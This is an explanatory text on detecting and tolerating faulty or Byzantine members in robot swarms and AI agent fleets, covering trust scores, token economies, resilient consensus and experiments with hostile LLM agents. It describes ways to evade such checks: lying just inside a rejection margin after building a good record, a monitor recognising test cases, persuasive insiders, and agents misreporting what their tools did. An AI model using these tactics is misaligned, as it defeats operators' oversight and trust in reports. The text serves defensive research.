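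Classifying every member correctly takes a little more testing. Thulasiraman and Su, in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, review results for random faults. In one, an observer of a large system of N units almost certainly classifies every unit correctly if it compares each with slightly more than log N others.

A swarm spread over a floor has roughly the kind of network that works badly for mutual testing, but an AI fleet can avoid this. Software agents have no fixed neighbours, so an operator can draw each agent's monitors at random from the whole fleet.

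The bigger difficulty for AI agents is the assumption that healthy testers are always right. One mistake can mislead the observer of the five-unit ring. Suppose that C is faulty and reports D as healthy. B correctly reports C as faulty, but A, although healthy, wrongly reports B as faulty. The observer blames B, the only unit involved in both "faulty" reports, and clears C. *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* leaves open what happens when truthful members are sometimes wrong.

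### Trust that builds up over time

Members that meet repeatedly can make up for unreliable tests by adding up many observations. Researchers have developed this idea for teams of robots, pairing it with evidence that a dishonest robot can't easily fake.

This work mainly targets the *Sybil attack*, in which one robot sends messages under many false identities. Any method that counts votes is vulnerable because the attacker can create its own majority. But all of those messages come from the same place, so their radio signals arrive from the same directions with similar strength. A receiving robot can measure this and give each message a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 suggests that the sender has a single identity.

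In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil combine these scores with the opinions of other robots:

1. Every robot broadcasts for a number of rounds. Each listener adds up the scores of each neighbour and provisionally trusts those that average at least one half.
2. The robots send one another their lists of trusted neighbours.
3. To reach a final verdict on a neighbour, each robot takes the majority opinion among the robots it provisionally trusts.

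Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues simulated this in a very hostile setting, with 1,000 false identities or robots sending under them for every 100 honest robots. There were also 50 *hidden adversaries*, which passed the radio check because they used only one identity each, but could give false opinions about others. The table gives the number of rounds the robots needed to have at least an even chance of getting the correct lists.

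| Honest robots | Rounds, own observations only | Rounds, sharing opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 |
| 100 | 32 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 6 |

Robots that rely on their own observations need more rounds as the group grows, because there are more verdicts to get right. If they share their opinions, they need fewer rounds as the group grows, because there are more honest opinions to combine. However, a 50% chance of success is a low standard, and the trials assumed that every robot could hear every other.

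The independent radio evidence allows honest robots to succeed when they are badly outnumbered. In the largest case, they made up less than 9% of the identities and would have lost an ordinary vote. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues point out that, without this evidence, a robot with more false neighbours than honest ones couldn't tell them apart. The method still needs honest robots to outnumber hidden adversaries among the neighbours that two robots share. It also doesn't expose those adversaries, which can keep sending false data under their own names.

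Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, generalise the idea to any evidence that is right more often than not. Each message from a neighbour comes with a trust score α between 0 and 1, and the receiver keeps a running total:

β = Σ (α − ½), summed over all messages so far

It trusts the neighbour as long as β is not negative. If honest neighbours score ½ + d on average and the scores are independent, the chance that it distrusts an honest neighbour after n messages is at most exp(−2nd²). The chance that it trusts a malicious neighbour has a similar upper bound.

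With d = 0.2, the limit is about 0.03% after 100 messages. If each of 10,000 members watches ten others, the fleet keeps 100,000 running totals, and about 144 messages from each neighbour are enough to reduce the expected number of wrong verdicts to one. As in the sequential tests, the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of members.

Without trust scores, honest members are guaranteed to agree on a value only if the number of malicious members is less than half the network's connectivity, which is roughly the number of separate routes between any two members. Yemini and colleagues prove that, with the scores, honest members can agree even above that limit, as long as they remain connected to one another. Honest members can also collect scores for a while before using anyone's data, which reduces malicious members' early influence. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023)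 reviews other sources of evidence about whom to trust, including robots' onboard sensors and their observed positions and behaviour.

Like the simple likelihood ratio, a running total reacts slowly when a member changes. Yemini and colleagues assume that a neighbour's average score stays the same. If a member behaves well for 1,000 messages, averaging 0.7, it builds up a total of 200. If its average then falls to 0.3, the receiver keeps trusting it for another 1,000 messages. This delay matters less for the radio check than for evidence about behaviour, because a false identity is false from its first message. Capping the total would help, as the similar limit in CuSum does.

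### Paying to send a report

Another approach limits how many reports a member can send. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, used a blockchain to identify and exclude Byzantine robots from a simulated swarm that had to make a collective decision. A *blockchain* is a shared record that every member keeps a copy of and no member can alter alone. It can also hold a *smart contract*, a program that every member runs on the same recorded data, so the swarm can apply common rules without a central computer. When Byzantine robots were present, the blockchain method did clearly better than an existing method.

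Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) extended this to real robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage of white tiles, which was 25%. Each robot made its own estimate using its floor sensor and could communicate only with robots within ten centimetres. Byzantine robots usually reported 0% whatever they had seen, as a robot stuck on a black tile might.

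The smart contract treats these reports as follows:

1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. This is the swarm's first estimate.
3. In each later batch of the same size, the contract rejects any report that differs from the current swarm estimate by more than 20 percentage points. The average of the rest becomes the new swarm estimate.
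4. Each robot whose report the contract accepted gets its 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens from rejected reports.

If the contract rejects three of 16 reports, for example, the three senders lose 120 tokens in total, and each of the other 13 robots gains about nine.

Robots need tokens to start with, so the contract also pays each one a basic income of 20 tokens when the blockchain reaches 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 blocks and so on. New blocks appear at least 15 seconds apart, so a robot can receive at most 12 of these payments over ten hours, enough for only six reports. A robot whose reports the contract keeps rejecting therefore soon has almost no influence, while one whose reports it accepts can continue indefinitely. The fee limits how often a robot can report, and the limit tightens after each rejection, whether or not the robot cares about tokens.

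### How the token economy performed

The main test used 24 robots, of which none, three, six or nine were Byzantine. Strobel and colleagues ran each case five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. The median error was 0.6 percentage points with no Byzantine robots and stayed below 2.2 points with nine. In other trials, where a quarter of the robots were Byzantine, a plain average of all estimates was off by more than 6.5 points. Results were similar in simulations where Byzantine robots sent random values or where the floor had a new layout each time.

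The swarm took longer to settle on an answer when more robots were Byzantine, because it took longer to collect enough valid reports. The margin of 20 points may also have allowed some false reports through at first. If a quarter of the first batch reports 0% and the rest report 25%, the average is about 19%, so the false reports are within the margin. In long runs the swarm's estimate did start too low, then rose as the Byzantine robots lost influence. Presumably some batches contained fewer false reports by chance, which raised the average enough for the contract to begin rejecting them.

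The penalties also affected some honest robots. In one simulated run with 18 honest robots, two earned much less than the others for the whole ten hours. They had sent inaccurate estimates before they had seen much of the floor. This kind of false alarm is milder than switching a member off, but its effects last because a robot with fewer tokens has fewer chances to earn more.

Strobel and colleagues then simulated swarms of 8 to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, and enlarged the floor for larger swarms to keep the robots equally crowded. The median error stayed below three points at every size. The time to reach agreement less than doubled, although the largest swarm was 15 times the size of the smallest. In one 600-minute run at each size, the estimate hardly changed after the first hour.

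The record grows in proportion to the running time, and faster in a larger swarm. With 120 robots it reached 73.6 megabytes after 600 minutes, which is manageable for a robot with a 16-gigabyte memory card. If the growth stayed proportional to the number of members, a fleet of 10,000 would produce a record of about 6 gigabytes in the same time. Every member keeps a full copy, so the fleet's total storage would grow with the square of its size, reaching about 61 terabytes.

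The arrangement depends on an honest majority, because an attacker that controls more than half of the robots can decide what goes into the blockchain. The number of robots was fixed and known in advance, which prevented Sybil attacks. For swarms that robots can join later, Strobel and colleagues suggest that existing members vouch for a newcomer by lending it some of their tokens, which they lose if the contract rejects the newcomer's reports.

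*Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco's doctoral thesis from the academic year 2025–26, develops the approach for robots whose owners don't trust one another. It starts from the problem that a blockchain can verify a calculation but not what a robot saw. Swarms using its method reached correct agreement with up to a third of the robots colluding to manipulate the result, and a token-based reputation system gradually reduced the influence of faulty or malicious robots.

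### Honest until a false report pays

The Byzantine robots in the 2023 experiments did not try to keep their reports within 20 points of the swarm's estimate, the margin beyond which the contract rejects a report. A more careful robot could report honestly, collect tokens and lie later. Strobel and colleagues discuss this strategy but did not test it. They argue that it would do limited damage because the contract would still reject any report outside the margin, however many tokens the robot had saved. The robot could only push the estimate slowly in one direction by sending reports just inside the margin.

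The rules make it possible to calculate how far that push could go. Suppose that a share f of the reports come from robots that always report 20 points above the current swarm estimate s, and that all the others report the true value p. The next estimate is

(1 − f) × p + f × (s + 20)

and repeated rounds bring it to a stable level where the error is

s − p = 20 × f / (1 − f)

| Careful liars among 24 robots | Final error, in percentage points |
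|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 12 |
| 12 | 20 |

One such robot does little harm. Nine of them would cause an error of 12 points, whereas the nine crude liars in the experiment caused an error of less than 2.2. They would also never run out of tokens, because the contract would accept every report and return the fee. If 12 of the 24 robots lied this way, honest reports would be at the edge of the margin. With any more, the contract would reject honest reports and share the honest robots' fees among the liars.

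As a defence, Strobel and colleagues propose that each robot first submit a coded version of its estimate, which it can't change afterwards, and reveal the number only when all the robots have submitted theirs. This stops a robot from copying other reports in the same batch. It wouldn't stop the strategy in the table if the previous swarm estimate remained visible, because a careful liar needs only that estimate. Strobel and colleagues also suggest running the calculation on encrypted reports. A narrower margin would reduce the possible error proportionally, but would reject more of the honest robots whose estimates are noisy.

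The damage has a limit here only because all the robots measure the same floor. AI agents often report on different things. If one agent reports that its code passed all its tests, there may be no other reports on that code for an outlier rule to compare it with. A good record doesn't help much when one false report can do serious harm, such as a report that a backup is safe to delete. An operator would have to require independent confirmation of such reports, however many accurate ones the agent had sent before.

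### What an operator of AI instances can enforce

The operator of an AI fleet can prevent false identities more easily than the designer of a robot swarm can, because the operator starts the instances itself. It can give each instance a credential, check every message against that credential and allow each instance one vote. The main gap is that an agent able to start other agents could create extra voters, unless the operator counts an agent and everything it starts as a single voter. The operator also has to keep the credentials out of the agents' reach.

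Strobel and colleagues justify the blockchain's extra computing and storage by the need for a tamper-proof record among members that don't trust one another and have no central infrastructure. A fleet with one operator doesn't need a blockchain, because the operator can keep a single central log that the agents can't edit. The operator can also replace the fee by allowing an agent fewer messages, or giving its reports less weight, after each rejection.

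Correct verdicts are harder to guarantee. A program can reliably decide some questions, such as whether a file exists or whether an agent's account of a command matches the log, but whether an agent has strayed from its task is often a matter of judgement. The operator can then measure how often monitors are wrong by giving them records whose correct verdict it already knows. The measurement covers only the kinds of misbehaviour in those records, and a Byzantine monitor might recognise the test and answer correctly.

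If errors are independent, majority votes can make up for mediocre monitors. Suppose each monitor misjudges 10% of members. A majority vote of five monitors is then wrong about 0.9% of the time, which is 86 wrong verdicts in a fleet of 10,000. With 11 monitors per member the expected number falls to about three, and with 15 to about 0.3. But if, for 1% of members, something in the record leads every monitor to the wrong verdict, the fleet gets about 100 wrong verdicts from those members however many monitors vote.

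An operator can remove some causes of shared error by choosing monitors at random, keeping them from seeing one another's verdicts before they vote, and excluding monitors that have read the same web pages as the agent they are judging. These measures can't make copies of one model independent, because the copies still share their weights.

The operator also cannot confirm an honest majority by asking the members. It needs evidence from outside their reports, as the robots got from radio signals. It could get this from tool logs or by re-running a sample of outputs on a trusted machine. If the operator can establish that even one monitor is reliable, it no longer needs an honest majority. By the logic of Chen's method, that monitor can test all the others in a fleet of 10,000 with 9,999 tests, though its own mistakes would limit the accuracy of the results.

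## Reaching agreement despite a faulty member

The methods described so far are all meant to identify the misbehaving member, but a group doesn't always need to know which one it is. If its members only have to agree on a number, such as a direction of travel or an estimate of how long a job will take, they can follow a rule that limits how far a few deviants can move the result. Such rules are called *resilient consensus*. The smart contract that discarded outlying estimates of the floor's colour worked in a similar way, but it relied on a record that all the robots shared, whereas many resilient consensus rules need only messages between neighbours.

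### How one stubborn member controls an average

The simplest way to agree on a number is for every member to keep replacing its value with the average of its own and its neighbours'. If the network is connected and everyone follows the rule, the values converge. But as Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) point out in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience*, a single member can pull the whole group to its value by never changing it.

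Suppose four normal members hold 10, 11, 12 and 13, and a fifth always sends 100. In each round, every normal member replaces its number with the average of all five. The normal members all hold 29.2 after one round, 90.5 after ten and 99 after twenty. A robot with a jammed sensor or an AI session stuck on one answer would have this effect without intending any harm.

### The classical limits

In the early 1980s, computer scientists worked out under what conditions exact agreement is possible. If up to f of n members may be Byzantine, a procedure that guarantees agreement among the normal members exists if and only if n is at least 3f + 1 and the network's connectivity is at least 2f + 1.

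A group of three can't guarantee agreement if one member is Byzantine. If A tells B "yes" but C reports that A said "no", B can't tell whether A told them different things or C is lying. Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each compare what A told them with what the other two say they heard, and go with the majority. If A is honest, at most one of the three accounts is false, so the majority is right. If A is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all compare the same three accounts and reach the same answer.

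The connectivity condition has a similar explanation. When a message has to pass through other members, f Byzantine members could corrupt it on up to f separate routes. With 2f + 1 separate routes, most copies arrive intact.

By these limits, a group of 10,000 could tolerate 3,333 Byzantine members. But *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports that exact agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages, which would be 3,334 rounds here. According to Pirani and colleagues, the classical methods also require every normal member to know the layout of the whole network and do complex calculations.

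### Discarding the extremes

A much cheaper method uses only the neighbours' values and lets the members approach agreement gradually. The standard version is the *Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced* algorithm, or W-MSR, which LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013. It has one setting, F, the number of deviants it has to withstand. As Usevitch and Panagou (2017) describe it in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, each normal member does the following in every round:

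1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer.
3. It discards the F lowest of the values below its own in the same way.
4. It takes the average of its own value and those that are left. The average can be weighted.

With F = 1 and equal weights, the first round in the group of five goes like this:

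| Own value | Values received | Discarded | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11, 12, 13, 100 | 100 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 10, 12, 13, 100 | 10 and 100 | 12 |
| 12 | 10, 11, 13, 100 | 10 and 100 | 12 |
| 13 | 10, 11, 12, 100 | 10 and 100 | 12 |

Plain averaging would have moved all four honest members to 29.2. In later rounds, the member at 11.5 closes three-quarters of the remaining gap each time, and the group settles on 12. Nobody had to identify the fifth member as faulty, and three of the four also discarded an honest member's value of 10.

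Lying selectively doesn't help the fifth member much. If it sends 0 to the two lowest members and 100 to the two highest, their new values are 11, 11, 12 and 12. If it keeps doing this, the gap still shrinks to a third of its size each round.

The rule protects the group because a value above every normal member's can only come from a deviant. If a member has at most F deviant neighbours, any such value is among the F highest it receives, so the member discards it. The same holds for values below every normal member's. A false value can therefore survive only if it lies within the range of the normal members' values. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines success as normal members' values staying within limits set by their starting values and converging on a single value.

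### A well-connected network that still fails

The discarding satisfies the first condition. Whether the members converge depends on who can hear whom, but connectivity is a poor predictor of convergence. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) give an example in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*.

Suppose 10,000 members are split into two teams of 5,000, and each member is linked to everyone on its own team and to one member of the other team. The network's connectivity is 5,000, which by the classical limit is enough to tolerate 2,499 deviants. If one team starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and F = 1, then every member has exactly one neighbour with a different value and discards that value. Both teams therefore keep their starting values forever, even with no deviants.

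No member of the network has enough neighbours outside its own team. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. The two groups needn't include everyone. The network of two teams is only 1-robust.

The guarantees for W-MSR also depend on where the deviants are and how they misbehave. In the *F-total* model, there are at most F deviants in the whole network. In the *F-local* model, there may be many more, but no normal member has more than F deviant neighbours. Researchers call a deviant *malicious* if it breaks the rule for updating its value but sends the same value to all its neighbours, whereas a *Byzantine* member can send different values to different neighbours.

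There are two main theorems:

- In the F-local model, normal members reach agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, even if the deviants are Byzantine.
- In the F-total model with malicious deviants, normal members are certain to reach agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

A counting argument explains the number 2F + 1. If a member holds the highest normal value and has 2F + 1 neighbours with lower values, at most F of those neighbours are deviants, so at least F + 1 are normal. The member discards only F of the lower values, so at least one normal value remains and lowers the member's own. Pirani and colleagues report that for every F there is a 2F-robust network in which W-MSR fails, so the requirement can't be relaxed in general.

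The condition in the second theorem also depends on how many members have enough neighbours outside their group. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if, for any two separate groups, every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s members of the two groups combined do. With s = F + 1, at least one of those s members is normal, since there are only F deviants.

A fully connected network of n members is r-robust, where r is n/2 rounded up, so by the first theorem it can withstand F Byzantine members if n is at least 4F + 1. For one Byzantine member, the theorem applies only if the network has at least five members in total, as in the example, whereas the classical methods need only four.

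### Networks for thousands of members

It would be impractical for ten thousand members all to listen to one another, but fortunately they don't need to. Zhang and colleagues studied networks in which each possible link exists at random with the same probability. As n grows, such networks become r-robust when the average number of neighbours passes about

ln n + (r − 1) × ln ln n

For F = 1, r has to be 3, and the formula gives about 14 neighbours for 10,000 members and 19 for a million. Random networks become r-connected at the same threshold, so networks like the one with two teams are rare exceptions.

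An operator would want some margin, because the formula describes where the change happens in very large networks. A random network of 10,000 members with an average of 14 neighbours each can be expected to have about one member with fewer than three neighbours, and one such member is enough to prevent 3-robustness. Raising the average to 20 reduces the chance of having any such member to about 0.5%, and requires about 200,000 messages a round.

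Checking a particular network is much harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. One bad pair of groups is enough to show that a network fails, but nobody knows a fast way to be sure that no bad pair exists. With 20 members, there are about 3.5 billion ways to put each one in the first group, the second or neither. This is a problem for robots, whose links change as they move, and *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes the calculation as difficult to build into such systems. However, Pirani and colleagues cite a result showing that robots can still agree if their links, combined over a limited period, form a sufficiently robust network.

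The alternative is to build a network whose robustness is known from the start, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) recommends. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for designs with as few links as possible. In an especially simple design by Usevitch and Panagou, the members form a ring and each listens to the k members before it. This network is k/2-robust (rounded up) whatever its size, so listening to five neighbours each is enough for F = 1.

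The ring is slow because a value can move at most five places per round. In a ring of 10,000 members, a value from one member takes 2,000 rounds to reach everyone. In a random network where each member has 20 neighbours, it could reach nearly everyone in about four rounds. AI agents have no fixed neighbours, so a random network with a few spare links seems the better choice for them.

### A fixed share of deviants

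These numbers of neighbours are small because F stays at 1 as the group grows. If a fixed share of members go wrong, both the number of deviants and the number of members that happen to have several deviant neighbours grow with the group.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 members are deviants and each normal member has 14 neighbours chosen at random. A normal member has 0.14 deviant neighbours on average, but more than 80 normal members will have two or more. With F = 1, those members can let a false value through, and their neighbours may then mistake it for an honest one. This can't happen in a group of 100 with a single deviant, because no member can have two deviant neighbours.

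Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, describe a version of W-MSR for networks where up to a share f of any member's neighbours may be malicious. Each member discards up to that share of its neighbours' values at both the high and low ends. The guarantee holds if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one contains a member with more than a share 2f of its neighbours outside the group. In a fully connected network split into halves, each member has about half of its neighbours in the other half, so the guarantee covers at most about a quarter of the members being malicious.

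The limit on the share of deviants also has to hold among each member's neighbours, and in small samples it often won't. Suppose 10% of the whole group are deviants, and a member listens to 20 others chosen at random and discards up to two values at each end of the range. About a third of the time, three or more of those 20 will be deviants. To make this less likely to cause a problem, the member would have to listen to many more others or discard a larger share of the values.

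### What a deviant can still do

The group of five settled on 12, although the four honest values average 11.5. The fifth member caused this difference, and it would have had the same effect by sending 13, a value that looks ordinary. A shift within the range of the honest values hardly matters when they are close together, but it can do a great deal of harm when, for example, honest estimates of a job's length run from two hours to forty.

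Pirani and colleagues describe a more basic limitation. If only a deviant knows its true starting value, it can lie about that value and then follow the rule faithfully, and no procedure can detect the lie. They also give a theorem about groups in which each member has private costs and the group looks for the value with the lowest total cost. Any procedure that always finds the best value when everyone is honest also lets a single deviant lead the group to any value undetected. A procedure that prevents this must therefore sometimes miss the best value even when every member is honest.

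Discarding outlying values can make a group ignore an honest minority. Pirani and colleagues consider a group of honest members in which a few prefer the value a, everyone else prefers 0, and the best compromise lies in between. If no member has more than F neighbours in the minority, the members discard the minority's values and the whole group ends up at 0. If only one AI agent had read a change to the specification, it could lose its influence in the same way.

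Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the agents' starting estimates. Suppose four agents are planning staffing for next week. The normal requirement is ten workers, and each agent has learned of a different event that will need two more workers. Each agent starts with an estimate of 12, but the right answer is 18. W-MSR would keep them at 12, because it guarantees that their estimates stay within the starting range.

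Decisions that involve several numbers need more members. Running W-MSR on each number separately keeps each one within its own range, but the combination may not be a reasonable compromise between the honest proposals. If three honest members each want to give the whole budget of 100 to a different project, each project's range is 0 to 100, so giving all three projects nothing, or 100 each, would count as safe. Other methods keep the result to true compromises, but according to Pirani and colleagues, they need at least (f + 1)(d + 1) members for d numbers and f deviants, or eight for three numbers and one deviant.

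Plans and code don't fit this framework, because there is usually no sensible halfway point between two programs. A group can vote on finished proposals or score them, but the result then depends on how well the members judge.

### Measuring the error and cancelling it

Some methods bring detection back in so that the group can reach the exact average. In *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022), Zheng, He and colleagues have each member send its neighbours its new value together with the values it received in the previous round. Each neighbour then makes two checks:

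1. Did the sender quote my own value correctly?
2. Does the sender's new value follow from the values it quoted?

The second check works because neighbours know the formula and its weights. If the formula gives 12 for the quoted values but the sender announces 15, the neighbours know the error is 3 and can adjust their own values to cancel it. They tolerate small errors that die away, and cut off members that keep causing trouble. Zheng and colleagues prove that the remaining members converge on the exact average of their own starting values.

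Both checks assume that no two misbehaving members are neighbours and that each sends the same message to everyone. These are strong assumptions in a large group where a fixed share of members misbehave. Neither check catches a false starting value. To apply the second check to AI agents, an operator would have to re-run the model, because a language model doesn't update its answer by a known formula.

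Pirani and colleagues review an older approach that doesn't need the extra messages. If the connectivity is at least 2f + 1, a member can work out everyone's starting values by finding a set of suspects whose interference would explain the sequence of values it has seen. This means trying a handful of suspects in a network of six with one deviant, but a large fleet with several deviants has far too many possible sets to try.

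Another method in the survey applies when members repeatedly measure the same unknown quantity. Each member compares its estimate with its neighbours' and raises a flag if the difference exceeds a threshold that changes over time. Either the normal members all detect that an adversary is present, or their estimates converge on the truth, so a deviant can't cause lasting error without revealing that something is wrong. The flag doesn't correct the error, so the group has to stop and deal with the problem each time.

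### Can language models agree at all?

All these theorems assume that normal members follow a fixed rule. Language models that simply exchange messages don't, and in 2026 several research groups tested how well such models reach agreement.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

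Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Of the two open models, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the agents that there might be Byzantine agents also lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate, from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents in a group with eight honest ones, all using the larger model. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. The honest agents mostly ran out of time without agreeing and rarely settled on a bad number, so an operator would at least have noticed the failure. The Byzantine agents were weaker than the theory allows because they had to send everyone the same message. With one to three of them, the group was also within the classical limit of n ≥ 3f + 1. That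 limit means only that some procedure would work, and the agents' discussion evidently did not.

These were small models, and newer ones do much better in some settings. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, used six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families on a staffing problem much like the one above. Each of four agents knew one private fact, and for some roles the right answer lay outside all their first estimates. When the agents exchanged explanations, 91.7% of groups finished in agreement and close to the right answer, compared with 3.3% when they exchanged only numbers. Most groups therefore reached the answer because of the explanations, which a purely numerical rule ignores.

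The rate fell to 38.3% on a harder task, even with explanations. Six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. In 30% of the runs with explanations, the agents' median answer was accurate but the agents still disagreed.

None of Gao's agents was Byzantine, but some left partway through, which resembles a crash fault. When a member that had shared its explanations left without notice, 41 of 48 groups still reached accurate agreement, compared with 43 of 48 when nobody left. With only one run for each combination of model, problem and condition, that difference is weak evidence of an effect.

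### Filtering what the agents see

Anand and Pappas tested whether discarding extreme values helps language models. Fifteen honest agents, running the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. They saw only the previous round's proposals. The Byzantine agents tried to split the group by pushing some members towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

With B Byzantine agents, the filter removed the B highest and B lowest proposals before an honest agent saw the list. The agent then chose its next proposal freely. W-MSR instead compares values with the member's own and fixes how the member averages the remaining ones. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in ten trials of each case. *Temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is.

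| Temperature | Two Byzantine agents, no filter | Two, filtered | Four, no filter | Four, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The unfiltered rates are erratic, as one would expect from ten trials, but the filter clearly helped. Without it, groups with six or nine Byzantine agents almost never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

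An operator won't usually know how many agents are Byzantine, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter to remove six proposals at each end when there were actually four, two or no Byzantine agents. The agents agreed in every trial. Without the filter, they agreed in only 60% of trials even when none were Byzantine. The filter therefore helps in some way besides blocking lies, probably by showing every agent nearly the same short list of middling numbers.

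The filter also kept working when there were more Byzantine agents than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their adversaries didn't know about the filter and pushed towards extreme values, which it removes by design. An adversary that stayed within the range of the honest agents' values could evade it. In a network where some agents couldn't hear all the others, the filter added little if the network met the theoretical condition, because most groups then agreed without it.

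*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested W-MSR against more capable attackers. Three honest agents using Qwen3.5-9B had to agree on a position from 0 to 20 with one hostile insider among them. Without an attack, they agreed in 46% of games. An insider that always took the most extreme position reduced this to 24%, and W-MSR raised it to 37%. An insider trained to keep the others' positions apart reduced it to 14%, and W-MSR raised it to only 23%. W-MSR filters the numbers agents send, but an agent can still be persuaded by the messages that come with them.

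### Agreeing on answers in words

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted the idea of discarding to written answers. Answers to a maths problem have no highest or lowest, so each agent gives them scores. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus or SAC, each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
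2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores them itself.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest, then repeats the process from step 2.

A bad answer can only score too low, so agents discard the lowest-scoring answers, and the network needs to be (F + 1)-robust rather than (2F + 1)-robust. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, because it ensures only that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns these scores itself, so if it can't recognise a correct answer, the guarantee does little to keep out wrong ones.

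Lee and colleagues compared SAC with an existing method, CP-WBFT, in which agents report their confidence and the group favours confident answers. The Byzantine agents gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence. Each group had seven members, four of them honest agents using the stronger of two models. The table gives the average accuracy of those four before and after six rounds of discussion in a fully connected group.

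| Test and stronger model | Byzantine agents | Self-reported confidence | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks MATH sample, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Trusting agents' own reports of their reliability did severe damage, most of which SAC prevented. But in three of the four tests, the strong agents would have done better without any discussion. In the first three tests, the groups also included two honest agents running a weaker model. These agents gained from SAC, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. The method therefore makes most sense when an operator has agents of mixed ability and doesn't know which are good.

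SAC does less well against an insider that argues persuasively. In Ju and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions, honest agents got 69% right without an attack and 25% with a trained insider present. SAC raised accuracy under attack to 37%, and a version of W-MSR raised it to 46%. Training the honest agents on examples of such attacks brought their accuracy back to 69%, although Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the insider to get round this defence.

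Another option is to use separate agents as judges. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) tests a design in which up to nine worker agents write answers and more capable evaluator agents score them. Its simulated attacks include evaluators that give full marks to Byzantine workers and zero to honest ones. Lee and colleagues object that this design requires every evaluator to see every worker's answer and works poorly when scores vary widely.

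These experiments used few agents. Lee and colleagues used at most nine, and Anand and Pappas tested at most 24 without a filter. SAC takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, because each agent answers once and then scores and revises in every round. With six rounds, seven agents need 91 calls per question, compared with seven calls if each agent only answers. At the same number of rounds, 10,000 agents would need 130,000 calls, and each scoring call would get longer with every neighbour the agent listened to.

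## Outlier detection applied to AI agents

Agreement rules limit how far a faulty agent can move a group's answer, but an operator who wants to stop or repair that agent still has to find it. The robot detectors flagged members whose speed, turning or distance from the others was unusual. AI agents have no physical movement to measure, so a detector needs other evidence of their behavior.

### What an agent leaves behind

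The most obvious evidence is the text an agent produces, including its messages, its final answer, and its reasoning where the operator can see it. Detectors usually use a language model to convert this text into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so an operator can measure how far one agent's output is from the others'.

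Tool calls are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. An agent that deleted a file can write that it only read it, but if the software around the agent logs every call, the log will show the deletion. The same logs make it easy to measure how many tokens each step used and how long it took. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, uses far more tokens than others doing similar work.

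Messages between agents also form a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows. Some faults are easiest to see in this graph. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes "message storms", in which agents exchange so many messages that the task fails, and chains of delegation, in which an agent keeps passing its work to subagents until it hits a limit.

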